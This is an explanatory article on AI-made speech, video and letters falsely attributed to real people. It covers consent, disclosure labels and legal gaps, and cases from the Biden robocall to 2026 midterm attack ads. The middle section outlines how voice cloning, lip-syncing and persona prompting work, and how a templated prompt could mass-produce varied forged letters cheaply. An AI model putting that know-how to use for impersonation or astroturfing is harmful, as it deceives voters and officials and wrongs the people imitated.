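# AI-Generated Advocacy Attributed to Real People Without Their Consent

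## What is AI-generated advocacy falsely attributed to a real person?

AI-generated advocacy falsely attributed to a real person is speech, video, images or writing, made with an AI system, that presents an identifiable person, without their agreement, as supporting a candidate, product or cause. Examples include a phone message in a president's voice, an advertisement in which a film star recommends a dental plan, and a letter to a government agency signed with the name of a resident who knows nothing about it. The person may be famous or obscure, living or dead.

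The practice is older than AI. In the 1980s, Christian Dior's New York company lost a lawsuit over an advertisement that used a Jacqueline Onassis look-alike. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) includes this and several similar cases. Generative AI has increased the speed, precision and scale of the practice, and people with almost no expertise can now quickly make a convincing likeness of someone.

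*False attribution* means presenting words or support as coming from a real person who did not give them. A *false endorsement* is a false attribution of support for a candidate, product or cause. Political attack videos often contain false attributions that are not endorsements, such as embarrassing words that an opponent never said. A *digital replica* is a computer-generated likeness of an identifiable person's voice, face or body. A *voice clone* is a replica of a person's voice that can speak any text. Cloning systems work from a sample of the person speaking, according to *Labor, Power, and Belonging* (2025).

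The word *deepfake* dates from 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic images with other people's faces swapped in. It now covers realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images and video of real people or events, though definitions differ on whether a deepfake has to deceive anyone. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) includes anything that falsely appears to be an authentic recording of a person, whether or not it deceives viewers. A Pennsylvania criminal statute covers only likenesses that would probably deceive a reasonable person.

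These terms for recordings don't fit a forged letter, which contains no face or voice but is still a complete false attribution.

### Words, delivery and support

A fabricator can invent a person's words, their delivery of words they really wrote or said, or their support for a position. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

The clearest case is a message that the person never gave. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters got a robocall in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November.

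Cases in which the words are real but the delivery is invented are harder to judge. The documentary *Roadrunner* used a clone of the late chef and television host Anthony Bourdain's voice, and the Prindle Institute points out that the clone spoke text Bourdain had written. Senate Republicans' campaign committee also relied on the words being real in 2025, when it animated a quotation that Senator Chuck Schumer had given to a news site, which had published it only as text. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, responded in NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) that the committee could have put the quotation over a photograph. Farid's argument is stronger, because a voice and a face add tone, timing and apparent feeling, which change what a sentence means. The synthetic Schumer, for example, grinned and repeated the line.

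A clone that reads out a person's real words can also include invented ones. When the same committee had a clone of the Texas candidate James Talarico read out his old posts, it added admiring asides, such as "Oh and best for last!" in the NRSC's own transcript. KEYT reported that there was no evidence he had made such comments.

Support is a separate matter because a person can convey it without words. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, defines an endorsement in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A famous golfer who silently hits balls in a commercial therefore endorses the balls. Support can also lapse, so a paint company that changes its formula has to ask the contractor who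 praised the old paint whether the praise still stands. The guides cover only products, services, brands, companies and industries, but their reasoning applies fairly well to candidates and causes.

People can fabricate support without AI. Roberts (2023), in *How to do things with deepfakes*, gives the example of showing people a genuine recording of a speech someone made years ago as though it expressed that person's current politics.

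Advocacy can be falsely attributed to a person even if they would have agreed with it had someone asked. Support is something a person gives, and many people hold opinions that they choose not to lend their names to. The Prindle Institute asks whether Bourdain would have said these things in this way, which is a reasonable test of accuracy for a documentary but the wrong test for advocacy.

Roberts distinguishes between two kinds of deepfake, which helps explain why this material can be effective. Some are fake records of an event, such as a conversation between two politicians that the viewer overhears. Others address the viewer directly, as when a fake military official urges the population to flee. Fake records work by changing what people believe, whereas a fake appeal can move listeners straight to action, as a forged summons does. Advocacy tends to be a direct appeal to vote, buy, sign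 or write to a regulator. One fake video showed a union leader urging members to reject a contract he had negotiated.

### Consent and disclosure

Whether the person agreed and whether the audience knows are different questions, and Rothman argues that regulation of deepfakes should turn on both. Every combination of answers occurs in practice:

- The country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke, openly used AI to release his first song in over a decade.
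- Indian politicians have sent voters clones of themselves, with their own full approval, and the voters may not have known that they were dealing with a clone.
- The Schumer video had the words "AI GENERATED" in a corner and no consent from Schumer.
- The dental advertisement with a synthetic Tom Hanks had neither his consent nor any honesty towards the people watching.

A *disclosure label* is a notice telling the audience that AI made or altered the content. Labels vary widely in quality. Under the FTC's standard, disclosures in endorsements must be difficult to miss and easy to understand, and small white text shown on a pale background for five seconds fails that standard. Farid made a similar complaint about the Schumer label, given how fast people scroll.

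Even with a perfect "AI generated" label, viewers learn that no camera recorded the scene but not whether the person backs the message. Rothman notes that people may still think the person authorised or sponsored an openly fake video. Technical aids also cannot, by themselves, establish that anyone consented. A *watermark* is a signal in the content itself showing that an AI system made it, and *provenance* is information about where a file came from and how it changed.

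American laws mostly address either consent or deception, but not both. Rothman finds that most state laws on the *right of publicity*, the legal right to control commercial use of one's name, voice and likeness, permit a deceptive replica as long as the holder of the right authorised it. More than two dozen states have laws on political deepfakes, but The American Prospect reports that most of them only require campaigns to disclose the use of AI. A campaign can comply with such a law without contacting the person in the video.

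The *scope of consent* is the set of uses a person agreed to when allowing their name or likeness to be used. According to Rothman's account of *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a company paid two voice actors for recordings, told them the recordings were only for research, and then cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers. Rothman calls such cases "deceptively-authorized" deepfakes. The category also includes cases where permission came from someone other than the person shown, such as a licensee, a parent, or a platform relying on unread terms of service. The problem is more serious in advocacy, because an actor who licenses their face for a film has agreed to appear in something, but the contract is very unlikely to cover expressing an opinion about a Senate race.

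### Where the boundaries lie

**Parody** borrows a likeness to make a point that the audience understands to be the parodist's own. The FTC does not treat an obviously fictional scene, such as two unnamed shoppers chatting about detergent, as an endorsement. Real cases are harder to classify. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) describes cartoonish videos for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate that worked more like memes than deepfakes. It also describes a dispute in New York, where Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign's AI advertisement that the Republican called satire. A parody may hurt the person it depicts even if it fools nobody. The epistemologist Cailin O'Connor told Walker that viewers who recognise a fake can keep the bad feeling it gave them about the person.

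Using **an authorised clone** is not false attribution if the person approved that particular message, but it can still mislead the audience about what they are hearing.

As **ghostwriting** shows, whether words are falsely attributed to someone depends on whether that person adopted them, not on who wrote them. A letter drafted by a chatbot is a person's own if that person read it and chose to send it. Under the FTC's guides, an actor who reads a scripted line about a favourite exercise machine endorses the machine, because viewers will think the actor means it. A paid actor who secretly dislikes the machine is deceiving people, which the guides also forbid, but the endorsement is not falsely attributed.

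A form letter is a kind of ghostwriting in which an organisation writes one text and thousands of people sign it. Federal agencies receive enormous numbers of public comments, including more than 20 million in the 2017 net neutrality rulemaking. The Center for Progressive Reform sees these mass comments as evidence that the public wants a part in government, and treats comments attributed to people who did not submit them as a further problem. Identical wording is weak evidence of false attribution, because ten thousand matching letters may come from ten thousand willing signers.

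**An invented persona** involves no real person. Rothman calls such personas fictional deepfakes and gives the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood as an example. No real person's consent or reputation is at stake, though the public can be deceived just as badly. This is no longer true if the persona looks or sounds too much like someone who exists. *Astroturfing*, an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people, can use invented people, real names without permission, or real, willing signers whose organiser stays hidden.

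### Who is wronged

The person named loses control over what views others attribute to them. Their reputation may suffer, and people who earn money from endorsements may also lose income. Relatives and business partners can be hurt too.

The audience votes, buys or makes other decisions based on false information. It also has less reason to trust genuine recordings, which creates the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake.

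Advocacy nearly always has an opposing side, and false attribution harms it too, though Rothman's account of harms does not list it separately. A false endorsement takes votes from a rival candidate or sales from a competing firm, and forged letters sent in large numbers outweigh the honest letters of people who disagree.

One of these wrongs can occur without the others. An Indian candidate's undisclosed clone of himself may mislead voters but does not injure him. A forged letter can defeat opponents of its position even if the supposed signer never hears of it. A law written for one party therefore often does little for the others. The tort of false light protects the person shown, but only if the portrayal would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and most false endorsements are blander than that. A California court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over a fictionalised interview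 in a docudrama partly because it found that the interview would not expose her to hatred or ridicule. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices to protect consumers and unfair methods of competition to protect honest rivals, but it applies only to commerce. New Mexico's 2024 election law is unusually broad. It allows claims by the person falsely shown, a candidate, a public prosecutor, or an organisation representing voters who might be deceived.

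### One sentence, four ways

Suppose a campaign wants a city council to receive this sentence from Ruth Keller, an imaginary retired nurse: "I support the new bus line and ask the council to fund it." In the last three versions below, Keller has not agreed to anything.

| Version | Words | Delivery | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved form letter | The campaign's, adopted by Keller | Keller sends it | Real |
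| Unapproved letter | Invented | The campaign sends it in her name | Invented |
| Labelled clone | Invented | Fabricated, and the audience knows | Invented |
| Unlabelled clone | Invented | Fabricated, and the audience does not know | Invented |

The two letters are identical, so a clerk can't tell them apart by comparing the text. They differ only in whether Keller agreed, and the clerk would have to ask her to find out. The attribution is still false if she likes the bus line, because the council counts a supporter who never came forward. Residents on the other side face a tally that is wrong by one, or by several thousand if the campaign worked from a mailing list.

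The labelled clone adds Keller's face and voice. The label corrects the false impression that she stood in front of a camera, but not the more important one, that she approved the sentence. A council member who reads the label might well assume that she licensed the video. If she had approved the sentence, the same video with the same label would not have wronged anyone.

If the video has no label, her neighbours believe they watched her say it. Keller can disown a letter by saying that she never sent it, but to disown the video she has to contradict what people saw and heard. If she had consented, the unlabelled clone would give the council her real opinion and mislead them only about how the video was made. Rothman would regulate that version too, since it deceives the public. The harm looks slight when the subject is a bus line, but it is larger when the performance is part of the message.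 If a candidate's clone telephones a hundred thousand voters by name, each of them thinks that the candidate took the trouble to call.

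## How are a person's voice, face and writing copied?

A campaign would need only a few seconds of Ruth Keller's speech and a photograph to make the clone in the example above, and only her name to write the letter. This is enough because the model has already learned from a very large number of other people how voices, faces and sentences vary, so it needs a sample only to place one person within that variation.

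### Voice

Early speech software joined fragments of one speaker's recordings into new sentences, so imitating each new voice required a large database of that person's recordings (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). Developers now train models on other people's speech first. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, trained their model on 6.1 million hours of speech, and it can imitate a new voice from one short clip.

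A cloning system usually begins with a *speaker encoder*, which turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. The list is the same length however long the recording is (*Confucius4-TTS*, 2026). In ZONOS3-Mini, it has 192 numbers. Developers train these encoders to give similar lists for two recordings of the same person and different lists for different people, so the encoders have to discard the words and keep what distinguishes the speaker.

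A generator takes this list and a new text and predicts the sound piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words. ZONOS3-Mini predicts ten numerical codes for each fifteenth of a second, and a decoder turns the codes into a sound wave. Because the text and the speaker are separate inputs, the text can be anything. With *Confucius4-TTS*, it can even be in a language the person doesn't speak.

Some systems generate speech directly from a recording instead of from a list of numbers describing the voice. This preserves more of the speaker's rhythm, but also the room's echo and hiss. Clark and colleagues compared the two methods on everyday recordings, using an automatic measure of similarity to the real speaker. Speech generated from the list of numbers scored 77 out of 100, while speech generated from the raw recording scored 58.

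*Voice conversion* is a separate technique in which a performer speaks the line and software replaces the performer's voice with the target's. The intonation comes from the performer, so the technique suits a forger who wants to control the delivery.

Three seconds of audio is now a common minimum. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, and the Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) both give that figure. More audio helps, up to a point:

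- In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' average rating of similarity to the real speaker was 3.87 for a two-second sample, 4.02 for six seconds and 4.03 for eight.
- In *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, an automatic similarity score rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute the speech became badly garbled.

Clean audio matters too. Moderate background noise in the sample made the Turkish system skip between 29% and 49% of the words it was given. One clear interview answer is therefore more useful for cloning a voice than an hour of noisy rally audio.

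Sun and colleagues report that voice-cloning models tend to pull a voice towards the average and lose some of its individual features. Even so, in one experiment they describe, listeners mistook clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Anyone can download the voice-cloning model ZONOS3-Mini and run it on a laptop or phone, where no company can check that the speaker consented.

### Face

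*Lip-syncing* edits genuine footage. The software typically hides the lower half of the face in each frame, and a network generates a mouth that matches the new audio. *EfficientSync* (2026) traces this method to early systems such as Wav2Lip. During Wav2Lip's training, a second network, already trained to detect whether lips and sound matched, penalised the first for mismatches. The head movements and background stay as the camera recorded them. This helps a forger because details such as the podium and audience are real, and a viewer who looks up the event will find that it took place.

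Hands passing in front of the face and changing light still cause problems. Many recent systems use *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Diffusion models produced more realistic mouths but were too slow for live use. *ComplexSync* (2026) and *Lip Forcing* (2026) both describe versions intended to run in real time.

Animating a still photograph is harder because the software has to invent all the movement. *Beyond Monologue* (2026) describes how early methods predicted the positions of points on the face, or the shape of a three-dimensional face model, then drew the video from those. Newer methods build on diffusion models that have already learned to generate images or video. The product page for ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* advertises up to 59 seconds of high-definition video, with blinks and gestures, from one photo and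 one audio clip.

A photo shows one angle, one expression and one kind of lighting, so a model working from it has to estimate the rest, including how the person moves when talking. The avatar company HeyGen tried to fix this in *Avatar V* (2026) by using a short video of the person instead. The system copies speech rhythm, habitual small expressions and gestures as well as appearance. Public figures are more exposed to this than private citizens because good footage of them is easy to find.

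*Full generation* creates a video without an original scene to edit. Seedance 2.0, which TikTok's owner ByteDance released in China in February 2026, accepts a written description with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips for reference. It produces 4 to 15 seconds of video with matching sound. ByteDance's report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), says that lip movements can go wrong when several people speak.

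Some video generators don't let the user choose whose voice they produce. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes adding this ability to an existing generator with one small component and brief training. The user can then set the voice with a short recording.

### Writing and opinions

A language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next. If the text introduces a particular MP about to answer a question on rail fares, the likely words are the kind that MP would use. The model may have learned a good deal about a famous person in training, but for anyone else the user has to supply the material. The user can put a biography or writing samples into the prompt, have software search a collection of the person's writing for relevant passages, or *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on that writing. *Toward a digital twin of U.S.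 Congress* (Helm and Chen, 2025) used the second method, giving models access to a separate database of tweets for each member of Congress.

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of political imitation, used the simplest method, a prompt. The researchers took 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers the audience's questions. Half the panellists were politicians, and the others included journalists, business people and doctors. For each answer, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked for about 200 words in that person's style. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers without knowing that AI had written any of them.

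Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, when they saw one answer at a time, and 0.22 when they compared the real and imitated answers side by side. They gave lower ratings to real answers that carried the wrong person's name, so they weren't accepting every answer.

The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), also examines what the imitations argued. Participants had judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that the model had taken a different position from the speaker in 13. They estimate that this happened in about 13% of all imitations, although nobody had told the model which side to take.

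The comparison was somewhat unfair to the panellists, who were talking live on television while the model produced tidy prose. The researchers ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations for the ratings, but not every other difference between live speech and written prose. Agreement between raters was only modest. The study also did not test what happens when someone instructs the model to make a politician support a chosen cause, which is the case that matters most for false endorsements.

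Later studies had more mixed results. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compared Barack Obama's tweets with AI imitations, using software that scores emotional tone from 0 to 100. The median score was 20 for the real tweets and 97 for GPT-4o's imitations. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of people who aren't famous, giving several models five writing samples from each of about 400 authors. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly well. They did worse with blogs and forum posts, where their writing had a generic tone, and giving them more samples helped little.

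Fine-tuning helps much more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained writers' and AI models' imitations of award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, those readers had a 74% chance of choosing the AI version as closer to the author's style. These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do.

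How convincing an imitation is depends as much on who reads it as on how it was made. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers picked AI imitations of one person's messages at least as often as the real ones, while acquaintances picked the real ones most often. The study included only five strangers and seven acquaintances. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built an imitation of one of themselves from ten years of messages and had that person's friends and colleagues chat with it. The friends and colleagues preferred the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that could be due to guessing. Advocacy mostly reaches strangers, so a forger rarely has to fool people who know the person being imitated.

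### Invented quotations

A language model can also produce a false quotation when the user wanted a real one. If a campaign volunteer asks a chatbot what a senator has said in favour of a bill, and the software does not look up a source, the model writes the answer by predicting likely words, as it does with any other text. The result may be a plausible sentence that the senator never said, with quotation marks and a date, because real quotations look like that.

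The 13% of *Question Time* imitations that switched sides show that a model can get someone's position wrong without being told to. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) similarly reports that when models reasoned as particular politicians, some outputs used details from the politician's life to argue for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. This error is hard to catch because a reader who checks the biographical details will trust the argument more. Both experiments asked for imitations, not quotations, so neither shows how often a chatbot misquotes people.

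A forger knows that the senator never said the words and chooses them for a purpose. A volunteer who believes the quotation would probably withdraw it on learning the truth. If either of them puts it in a leaflet, it is a false attribution and the senator has the same complaint. The two cases differ in how much blame each person deserves and in how the false quotation could be prevented. Looking for the original speech would prevent the volunteer's mistake, but it wouldn't stop a forger, who already knows there isn't one. A volunteer who suspects that the quotation is invented and prints it anyway is much closer to the forger.

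### Thousands of letters

Imitating style hardly matters for letters attributed to ordinary people, because the official who opens one has probably never read anything else by the supposed sender. The letters only have to differ from each other. A program can insert each name on a list, perhaps with a town, an occupation and a personal reason, into the same instruction to a model. The model also selects among likely words partly at random, so even an unchanged instruction produces a different text each time.

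*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) used a similar arrangement to test 13 models. The researchers wrote prompts with slots for details such as the topic and the MP concerned, gave the models left-wing or right-wing personas, and collected 15 responses to each prompt. The study covered election disinformation, but the same procedure would work for letters. One person can now produce ten thousand different letters, so varied wording does not prove that many people wrote them.

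### Time, skill and cost

| | Earlier | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A large set of recordings for each new speaker, according to Sun and colleagues | A few seconds of audio; the system in *Alania-2* starts speaking about a tenth of a second after a request |
| Talking video | Filming or visual-effects work | A photo and an audio clip, with no shoot or studio, according to ElevenLabs |
| An author's style | A professional writer's fee | A median of $81 per author in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues |

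The drop in required skill may matter most. On HeyGen, a user can type a script and choose a presenter without understanding encoders or diffusion. The page for the company's current model offers a first video free, without a credit card.

The $81 covers fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words. Across authors, the cost ranged from $25 to $276. The $81 is about 0.3% of what the writers in the study would have charged for a manuscript of that length, but it excludes the human work of turning raw output into a readable book. Letters need much less of that work and no fine-tuning. Generating the text cost only $3 per 100,000 words, so ten thousand 200-word letters would cost about $60.

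## How has it been used in elections?

The voice clone in the best-documented election case cost about a dollar and took less than 20 minutes to make. Campaigns have since spent far more on such material, and they rarely hide their involvement. In the 2026 US midterms, most of the fakes came from candidates, party committees and political groups that paid to broadcast them. The fabricated part may be an instruction not to vote, an endorsement, a performance of words the person really wrote, or an entire scene.

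### The Biden robocall

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state answered their phones and heard a clone of Joe Biden's voice. It began with "What a bunch of malarkey," a favourite expression of Biden's, then told them that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again and that they should save their votes for November. The advice was false because people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

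Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call. He had recently done paid work for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips's campaign condemned the call and denied knowing about it. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to produce the audio. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. Kramer later said he spent about $500 in total. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

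Kramer also misused a second person's identity. The caller ID showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. (Biden's name wasn't on the ballot, because the state was holding its primary earlier than the national party allowed.)

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for sending false caller ID information. Kramer said he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had agreed a month earlier to pay $1 million for vouching for the caller's right to use Sullivan's number without properly checking. Neither penalty was for imitating Biden, although the commission had ruled within weeks of the call that federal robocall law covers cloned voices.

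New Hampshire tried Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts. Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he had meant it as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was little more than a straw poll because the national party had not approved it, that Biden was not a candidate in it, and that the recording never gave Biden's name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say which argument worked. Most of the arguments depended on that primary's unusual status, so they would be much less useful to someone who cloned the voice of a candidate on an ordinary ballot.

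Biden won easily on write-in votes, and The American Prospect judges that the call had limited impact.

### Endorsements from the famous and the dead

In August 2024 Trump posted a set of pictures on Truth Social, his social network, with the words "I accept!" One showed the singer Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and telling people to vote for him. Others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Swift had not endorsed anyone in the race. The set mixed AI images with a photograph of a real supporter. One picture still had the word "satire" on it from an earlier post, but by writing "I accept!" Trump was claiming to have received an endorsement. He later said that other people had made the images and that he knew nothing about them.

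Swift endorsed Kamala Harris the following month. She wrote that the fake endorsement had stirred her fears about AI and persuaded her to say publicly how she would really vote. She had backed Biden in 2020, so she might have endorsed Harris anyway. Few people could answer a fake with a post to more than 200 million followers.

Some AI-generated endorsements are attributed to dead people, who can't disavow them. In the spring of 2024, Anthony Hudson, a Republican running for a US House seat in Michigan, shared a video that used a clone of Martin Luther King Jr.'s voice to say he had "another dream", that Hudson would win. King's daughter Bernice condemned the video. Hudson later lost the primary.

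Shortly before Indonesia's general election in February 2024, Erwin Aksa, a senior figure in the Golkar party, posted a video in which Suharto introduced himself and asked people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto, a general who ruled the country for three decades, had died in 2008. The video got millions of views on X. Aksa said openly that it was made with AI.

Both men were well known to be dead, so the misleading part was their supposed support. King never heard of Hudson, and nothing in King's life suggests he would have supported him. The Suharto video is easier to defend, because Golkar was the political machine of Suharto's own government and he might well have continued to back it. But the party had changed a great deal between his leaving office and 2024, and he had no chance to judge what it had become. Many Indonesian voters were also too young to remember his rule, so they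 had little to weigh against the video's kindly, reassuring portrayal of him.

Such cases are less clear when family is involved. In January 2024, an AI-generated likeness of M. Karunanidhi, a former leader of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch. It praised the leadership of M. K. Stalin, his son and successor as head of the party. An heir may be the proper person to decide how a dead parent's likeness is used, but Stalin was also the person being praised.

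### Real words in an invented performance

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republican senators, maintains that animating an opponent's real words is fair. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, it released a video that animated a quote from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate: "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News while explaining why he thought the Democrats' argument about health care was gaining ground. In the video, he grins and seems to be enjoying the shutdown itself.

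When critics objected, the committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, wrote that AI was not going anywhere and that campaigns could "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Rodriguez was predicting what campaigns will do, and her argument would excuse an invented quotation as much as a real one. The committee's better defence is that Schumer did say the words and that the video had a label. An ordinary attack ad could also have taken the quotation out of context, so that complaint has little to do with AI, but the committee made up the grin.

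In 2026 the committee did the same to James Talarico, a Texas state representative and the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, but went further by mixing invented asides into his real posts. The American Prospect describes the label as tiny words in the bottom right-hand corner and warns that many voters could miss them and believe Talarico made the recording. KION, a California television station, reported that Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, called such videos dangerous and wrong and asked for national protections for ordinary people as well as politicians.

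Talarico's opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, released another video. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes a synthetic Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends by using a crayon to draw his own face, wearing a crown, on an open Bible. A notice about AI appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds, so viewers who scroll away sooner don't see it.

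Reporters give different accounts of how much of this speech was Talarico's. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, calls it a fabricated monologue. Walker reports that the ad combined real remarks about sex, God and Christianity, removed some of their context and changed some of the wording. These accounts are compatible, because Talarico never gave the combined speech even if it drew on his real remarks. The changes in wording weaken the argument that these are only the candidate's own words, because a viewer can't tell which words the campaign changed. Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

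Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations without AI, because the AI version tied him to a technology that many voters distrust. If she is right, a campaign that has damaging real quotations gains little by animating them.

### Invented words and scenes

Most of the other American cases are attacks in which a campaign made up the words, the scene or both. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns use AI almost exclusively this way. Some of these attacks are also false endorsements, because they show an opponent supporting a cause that the audience dislikes.

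Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released an AI-generated video in November 2025 that showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff supporting the government shutdown and dismissing the harm to farmers: "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Ossoff never said it. Ossoff had voted with most Democrats against the Republican funding bill, and Collins could have attacked that vote truthfully. The invented line made Ossoff sound contemptuous of Georgia's farmers, which his voting record could not do.

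Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, also targeted Talarico with an ad in which he appears in a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things." The ad was viewed online millions of times, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). The Washington Examiner reports that the group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign. Few viewers probably thought that a Senate candidate had recorded the song, but they could still have come away with a false idea of his views, since the joke relies on the audience taking the lyrics as an exaggeration of something he believes.

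Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes several ads in which the false message is mostly visual:

- A synthetic Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughs at cards with the words "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11."
- In Oklahoma, a group spent more than $200,000 on television time for an ad showing the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. It did not disclose the use of AI.
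- Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an ad in which Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, sell a "political delusion pill." Blakeman posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October, and only a few had a disclosure.

Viewers can recognise the pill ad as a sketch that expresses Blakeman's opinion. The El-Sayed ad is harder to excuse because its message is that he finds the murder of Americans funny, and the only evidence is an AI-generated laugh.

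Republicans also used these methods on each other. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an exchange in the Texas Senate primary between Paxton and the incumbent, John Cornyn. Paxton's ad suggested that Cornyn and a supposed opponent were secretly "in step," and ended with a disclosure in small type that some of it was satire. Cornyn's campaign replied with a synthetic Paxton driving a convertible with two women captioned "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2."

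Democrats have also made such videos, though less often. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes one in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey boxes with Donald Trump. The video uses Trump's likeness without his consent, but it attributes no opinion to him, and nobody is likely to think the fight took place.

### Borrowed experts in a foreign operation

American campaigns usually copy people voters already know, but the pro-Russian propaganda campaign that researchers call Operation Overload has often chosen people its audience has never heard of. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, it circulated a video in which Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier in France, seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The operation had taken genuine footage from her university's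 YouTube channel, in which she talked about a research prize, and replaced her speech with a clone of her voice.

Whoever made the fake could use Bourdon's real name, her post at a real university, and clear footage that anyone could download. Her opinion can't have been the reason they chose her, since she has no influence over German voters. German viewers had also never heard her speak, so they couldn't compare the clone with her real voice. A famous professor would have carried more authority, but many more people would have been able to spot the fake.

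The operation also publishes its own stories under the logos of well-known news organisations. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and Reset Tech, a nonprofit, counted 587 separate items from the operation between September 2024 and May 2025, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024. They linked the increase to easily available AI tools.

The operation also emails its fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, which is how it got its name. The emails waste the fact-checkers' time, and a published correction can bring a fake to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Someone like Bourdon faces an unpleasant choice about whether to respond, because a public denial may spread the false statement further than the original video did.

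### How common were these ads in 2026?

The most careful count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. Its first tally, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million spent on AI-made ads by late May. The September figures below come from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October figures come from its next count, as reported by Rogelberg and by Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

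| | To September 4 | To October 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads made at least partly with AI | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | Just under $80 million | Over $137 million |
| Republican share of ads | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of ads | 11% | 12% |
| Ads with an AI label | 31% | 27% |

For the whole of the 2024 campaign, the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

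After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter. It also reported that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, which doesn't fit well with the October count. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% in under four weeks, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more, nearly doubling the total, while everyone else released none. The 90% may be the Republican share of spending, which was already 88% in October, or it may come from a different way of counting.

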